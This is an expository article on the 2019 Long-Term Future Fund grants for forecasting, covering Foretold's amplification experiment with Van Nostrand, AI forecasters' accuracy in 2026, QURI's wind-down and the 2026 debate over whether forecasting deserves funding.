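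The cost figure is uncertain. It comes from a survey after the experiment and includes the value of the participants' time and the good they might otherwise have done with it. It leaves out the time the organisers spent designing and running the project, and including that time would make the ratio worse. The organisers estimated that a forecaster spent 30 minutes on a claim on average, compared with 45 for Van Nostrand. Unless only a few people answered each question, the group's total time was many times hers, so the 120% figure depends on valuing their hours far below hers.

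A smaller group might have been much more cost-effective. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, two of them would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. If those two supplied half of the group's information gain, the benefit/cost ratio would be above 3. But this assumes that any two forecasters would contribute that much, and the early ones may have been unusually good.

### How far to trust the result

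The organisers acknowledged the weaknesses. They had not planned a comparison group and added the crowdworkers only after the first round. The two groups also worked under different conditions. Crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three, and spent less effort. They did not know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so they could not look up how she had treated other books, and none used the more complicated distributions that protect a forecaster from large losses. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from forecasting skill.

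The sample was also tiny, with one evaluator, one book and eight researched claims. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the experiment. After seeing the results, the organisers doubled the network group's payments because the original scheme had been too harsh. This could not have changed the forecasts already made, but it means that this level of accuracy cost more than the advertised payments. In two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly. The good result is therefore the best of three attempts, although the organisers had intended the first two mainly to catch mistakes.

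Van Nostrand read the forecasters' evidence before giving the answers that decided their scores, so their comments may have moved her towards their forecasts. The organisers proposed repeating the experiment on questions with known answers and without showing her the comments.

Their general defence was that the work was an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. They wanted to try several ideas quickly, drop the bad ones and find practical problems before spending more, and they published all the data so that others could check for selective reporting. This is a fair justification for how they spent a small budget. It supports their modest conclusion that a crowd can sometimes predict a researcher's judgement well, but it gives no reason to rely on the 72% or 87% figures elsewhere.

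### What the organisers hoped to gain

The organisers mainly hoped to relieve shortages of skilled people in effective altruism, where a few trusted individuals allocate grants, assess job candidates and review research. Forecasters who did such work at 10% of the quality and 1% of the cost would still be useful. Given hundreds of factual claims, they could settle the easy ones and pick out those that needed an expert. Junior researchers could also show their ability by predicting what senior ones would conclude, without needing personal connections.

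Like the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, amplification offers a way round the problem of operationalisation, because forecasters can predict an evaluator's opinion on a question that has no agreed test, such as how close the world will be to AGI in a given year. The method is named after a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a person working with many AI assistants makes better judgements than they could alone, and a new AI system learns to imitate the result. The organisers hoped to learn something about that proposal, but their immediate aim was practical.

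They thought the most important questions might be the hardest to delegate, which would be a serious obstacle. They imagined a venture capitalist whose forecasters predict "no investment" every time. The forecasters are right in 99 of 100 cases, but the one company they miss is worth more than everything else. An average accuracy score would hide the failure. Weighting questions by importance helps only if someone knows in advance which ones matter. The participants also said they cared most about whether a question was interesting, then about the payout, and less about its value to the organisers.

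Another problem was that the payment rule penalized sharing information. Forecasters earned more by beating the aggregate, so anyone who shared a useful fact improved the aggregate and reduced their own reward. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they did not discuss the questions with each other.

One reader asked why this was better than hiring ten people to investigate ten questions each and paying them for the quality of their work. An employer can reward a clear explanation, or evidence that the employer is biased. Forecasters in this system earn money only by agreeing with the evaluator, so a forecaster who knows a fact that the evaluator won't find in 45 minutes does better to ignore it. Gooen accepted that forecasting was less flexible, but thought a standard process with measurable accuracy would be easier to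 improve.

Another reader worried that people from the same community might share Van Nostrand's mistakes, which would make them look more accurate than they were. Gooen answered that he did not claim the method came much closer to the truth, only that it could help people deliberate. The organisers' idea for dealing with shared mistakes was to have forecasters give their own opinion as well as their prediction of hers. Someone who predicted her well but disagreed with her would deserve a careful hearing.

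### AI forecasters in 2026

By the middle of 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled humans. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the other half from public data. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above them on the market questions, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement.

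The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems were competing against two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the objection because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had acknowledged the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Another objection concerns what the market questions measure, since entrants can see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So neither humans nor machines have clearly shown that they add much to a price anyone can look up.

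In other tests, people did slightly better than AI. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans finished first and second in a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, and a bot finished third. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* placed the best AI forecaster at 30 and professional human forecasters at 35 on a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up around the start of 2027.

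AI and human forecasters differ far more in cost than in accuracy. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

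Cheaper forecasts would change the 2019 calculation. If 45 minutes of an evaluator's time costs $40, an $8 forecast costs 20% as much and breaks even if it supplies 20% of the information that the evaluator's own research would. The 19 human forecasters needed to supply 120% to break even. But nobody has yet repeated the experiment with AI forecasters, and predicting one researcher's opinion of a historical claim is a different task from predicting an election. An AI system could also research the claim directly instead of guessing what a person would say about it. A trusted researcher could still check a random sample of its answers to estimate how reliable the rest were.

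People do not always act on a forecast just because it is cheap. Alexander also asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. The people he works with had recently put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he kept his hopes for it despite the forecasts, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems to judge well. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views.

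## From Foretold to QURI, and QURI's move to maintenance in 2026

Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019, while still programming Foretold. He wanted to build software that would help influential researchers reason better, a field he saw as neglected and promising, he explained in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026). According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, he worked on Foretold for much of 2018 to 2020, then stopped to focus on smaller applications and research.

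Nuño Sempere, who spent a few years as QURI's full-time researcher, introduced QURI's next forecasting tool, Metaforecast, in March 2021. Unlike Foretold, it didn't need a steady supply of forecasters or people to write and resolve questions, because it searched forecasts that people had already made on other sites.

### Squiggle and estimating with a model

QURI then moved further from collecting forecasts. In August 2022 it gave early users access to Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates, according to EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, a list of posts about the organisation. In Squiggle, as in Guesstimate, a user can write a range where an ordinary program would need a single number. Suppose a funder wants to know how many hours a new tool would save researchers each year:

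```
researchers = 20 to 200
hoursSavedEach = 1 to 10
researchers * hoursSavedEach
```

Squiggle treats "20 to 200" as a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true number is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. For positive numbers it uses a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and a median equal to the square root of the product of the two ends. The medians are therefore about 63 researchers and 3.2 hours each, for a median total of 200 hours, with a 90% range of about 39 to 1,020 hours. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range of 20 to 2,000, but both inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. The long upper tail raises the mean to about 326 hours, well above the median.

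The narrower range is correct only if the two inputs are independent, but a tool that saves each researcher more time might also attract more researchers. If the two numbers rose and fell exactly together, the range would be the full 20 to 2,000. The user has to notice such a link and write it into the model.

Unlike an aggregate of people's forecasts, a model shows the steps behind an answer, so a reader who doubts one input can change it and rerun the calculation. One person can build a model, and it can cover quantities that nobody will ever measure, such as the value of a research grant. Squiggle therefore avoided two of Foretold's difficulties, recruiting forecasters and resolving the questions. But someone still has to check the estimates against later events to learn whether a modeller is any good.

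QURI also built Squiggle Hub, a website for sharing Squiggle models and storing their earlier versions. In January 2025 Gooen introduced Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write Squiggle models. Another application, RoastMyPost, uses language models to criticise drafts and blog posts. QURI maintained Guesstimate throughout, and its public library grew to more than 17,000 models. That is a lot of use for a product Habryka had cited as a warning about low user numbers, although the count doesn't measure how many models affected a decision.

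### QURI's staff and funders

QURI was always small. Its other full-time employee after Sempere was Vyacheslav Matyuhin, a software engineer who worked on Squiggle. In about the year before June 2026, Gooen did most of the work himself. By then QURI had published more than 90 posts on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. Sempere's posts included a long list of causes that donors might support, brief evaluations of organisations working on the long-term future, and an experiment in estimating the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants for AI safety.

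Matyuhin had received $50,000 in the same April 2019 round as Gooen and Lagerros, but for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for effective altruists and rationalists (people who try to reason more accurately). By his account the grant kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week.

Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who had co-written the AI forecasting dictionary, served on QURI's board. Lagerros also later worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation led by Habryka that runs LessWrong. The people behind the 2019 forecasting projects kept working together, though not on the service Lagerros had proposed.

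Most of QURI's known early money came from funders other than the LTFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $461,000 for QURI in the first half of 2022 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 QURI had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, probably including Tallinn's grant, and $200,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Together, these two totals come to more than nine times the $90,000 that Gooen received from the LTFF in 2018 and 2019. Gooen also thanked the LTFF as a funder of QURI, along with Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the Foresight Institute and several individual donors. He gave no amounts or dates, so his list does not show whether the LTFF supported QURI again after 2019.

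### What the 2019 grants can take credit for

The LTFF's money clearly helped pay for Foretold, Lagerros's writing on AI forecasting, and the experiment with Van Nostrand. The case for crediting the grants with Squiggle is much weaker. Gooen had built Guesstimate in 2016, so the central idea of calculating with ranges was older than any LTFF grant, and other donors provided most of the known funding while QURI developed Squiggle. The grants may still have helped indirectly, since Gooen had about $65,000 of the LTFF's money left in October 2019, which probably helped him keep working in the field and build a record to show later funders. But he had worked on such tools before the grants and might have found other support. Matyuhin's later job at QURI is even weaker evidence that the grants contributed to Squiggle, because his grant was for a community centre.

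### Sempere's review of the fund's grants

At Gooen's suggestion, Sempere looked into what had become of the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, and sorted 23 of them by outcome in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021).

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
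| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The first two groups contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Without the grants that had very little information, the shares rise to 65% and 63%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first. He added that it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few large successes.

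Sempere aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time, so he searched only Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee. He followed up on some grantees with little online presence and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grantees he had little information about, who received over a third of the money, could therefore include successes as well as failures.

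Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and the public review does not name them. He published his assessments of only two individual grants, those for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and for Matyuhin's community centre, which he judged to be as successful as expected. He kept the rest private because he thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, especially since his judgements were speculative. Some of the LTFF's managers saw the full version, and some told him it was at least somewhat useful. He therefore gave no public verdict on Gooen's or Lagerros's grant.

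Sempere noticed that people who already had experience with the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Gooen had such experience, but a pattern across two dozen grants is weak evidence of how any one of them turned out.

### How Metaculus compares

Metaculus is a useful comparison because it received the same amount as Gooen in April 2019. A reader of Gooen's launch post, *Introducing Foretold.io*, asked how he planned to make Foretold different from Metaculus.

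Habryka had doubts about Metaculus too. He expected it to struggle without a dedicated team, or at least one person championing it full time. He was also concerned that it was competing with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. Metaculus had asked for $150,000, but he was not confident enough to recommend more than $70,000.

A year later he had changed his mind. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he explained a further grant of $65,000 by saying that Metaculus now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu. After using the site more, he thought its question writers were much better than the Good Judgment Project's at choosing questions that mattered to him. He also valued being able to enter probability distributions, one of the main features Gooen had wanted Foretold to offer.

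Metaculus found outside partners during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *2020*, Sempere's review of that year in forecasting, Metaculus ran a tournament that compared its users with infectious disease experts, and its users generally did better. It also ran a series of questions to help El Paso County in Texas plan its response, and arranged to forecast general news with *The Economist* in 2021. Open Philanthropy later gave Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its platform and services, expecting the money to provide better planning tools for Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others working on extreme risks from AI and engineered diseases.

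Habryka's view that a platform needs a full-time champion fits this history well. Gooen was also programming, running experiments and starting an organisation, and he moved on within about two years. Metaculus had people to lead it and keep writing good questions. But it had also started earlier and had a public audience, and Open Philanthropy's grant to Metaculus alone was about 60 times what Gooen received from the LTFF in 2018 and 2019. The comparison shows that a forecasting site could find users and funding, but not that Foretold would have done so under a different leader.

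A large grant also does not show that forecasts improved decisions. In a 2026 public argument about forecasting, one person said they had posted questions on Metaculus because they wanted the answers, but rarely changed their mind afterwards because most of the questions attracted few forecasts. A forecaster at the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, liked Metaculus but thought it had received a lot of money over five years without clearly changing much.

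### The June 2026 announcement

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost would stay online and get security updates but no major changes. QURI would formally shut down Foretold and Metaforecast, neither of which had worked for some time.

The change left QURI with no full-time employees, though it kept a couple of part-time contractors, and Gooen remained president of the board. Donors had committed enough money to cover basic maintenance for at least four years. Gooen expected the costs to fall, and said that influential researchers still used Guesstimate and Squiggle.

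Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In 2019 he had deliberately kept his forecasting work away from AI, but he had since become more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon. He had also felt limited by how much computing QURI could afford. After long deliberation, he decided he would probably do more good at DeepMind than by continuing QURI. He thought a full-time return was possible but unlikely.

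When a reader offered to take over QURI and expand it with about $1 million over two years, Gooen replied that raising money had never been easy, even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than that. He said most funders in effective altruism now focused on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The Future Fund had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, and Coefficient Giving had later opened a forecasting fund, but both had closed fairly quickly. He thought new donations from people who had made money from the AI company Anthropic might change this, though he had not seen that happen yet. He also warned that there was little to take over beyond the software, since QURI had no staff and not much intellectual property.

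The same reader asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not become successful businesses. Gooen said that their market was small and that reaching a larger one would probably have meant turning them into something else. He was unsure whether Squiggle offered enough to support a large company, especially as language models were changing how people use decision tools. He was also much more motivated to help altruists and nonprofits than to pursue corporate customers. In 2019 he had given similar reasons for seeking grants, and seven years of work on QURI had not produced a commercial alternative to them.

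### The dispute over funding forecasting

The closure of Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund affected far more than QURI. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, and cited Squiggle AI as an example of existing work. On 25 February 2026 it announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes some important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

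Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argued for going further in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, and had made money on others. He estimated that donors in effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and named Squiggle among the tools they had supported. He could point to results in other fields, such as hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but he knew of very few cases where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

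Abramovitch thought that forecasting's supporters had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. If forecasts were very useful, he argued, donors would spend most of their money on teams of forecasters or on answers to important questions, and much less on platforms. Hits-based giving could justify the early grants, but it also required funders to stop if no major successes followed. He suspected that forecasting survived because effective altruists enjoyed it, and because being right when others were wrong felt like useful work.

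The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on how to respond as their models became more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. Much of the benefit was confidential, the reply said, so readers can't check those claims. The best public example it gave was a tournament on risks to humanity's survival, in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. The institute learned that this prediction had helped persuade Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better tests, and the published request cites the tournament. That is a traceable effect on a funder's decision, but it doesn't show how much good the new tests did.

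The institute's head also thought it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure. He admitted that forecasting had had far less impact than he had hoped. Superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated progress in AI, and it would be more helpful to find people whose AI forecasts deserved trust.

Other people in the field agreed with much of Abramovitch's complaint. A member of the Swift Centre said most of the money had gone to platforms and research, when it was needed for helping decision-makers directly. The Swift Centre earned most of its income from such clients and was advising a British minister's team. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought it was too early to judge the field but saw little value in making forecasts still more precise. He knew of no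 important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. He thought much of the benefit came from the work behind a forecast, such as choosing useful questions and finding exactly where people disagreed.

An economist in the same discussion said that she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to help decide how large it should be, and that forecasts from even five people capture much of the benefit of a crowd.

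These replies make a reasonable case for paying forecasters to help with particular decisions, which is close to what Lagerros originally proposed. They offer much less support for building another general-purpose platform, as Gooen set out to do with Foretold. The $97,000 that the LTFF gave the two men in April 2019 was a tiny part of the spending that Abramovitch criticised, and most of the evidence in this argument did not exist when the fund made the grants.
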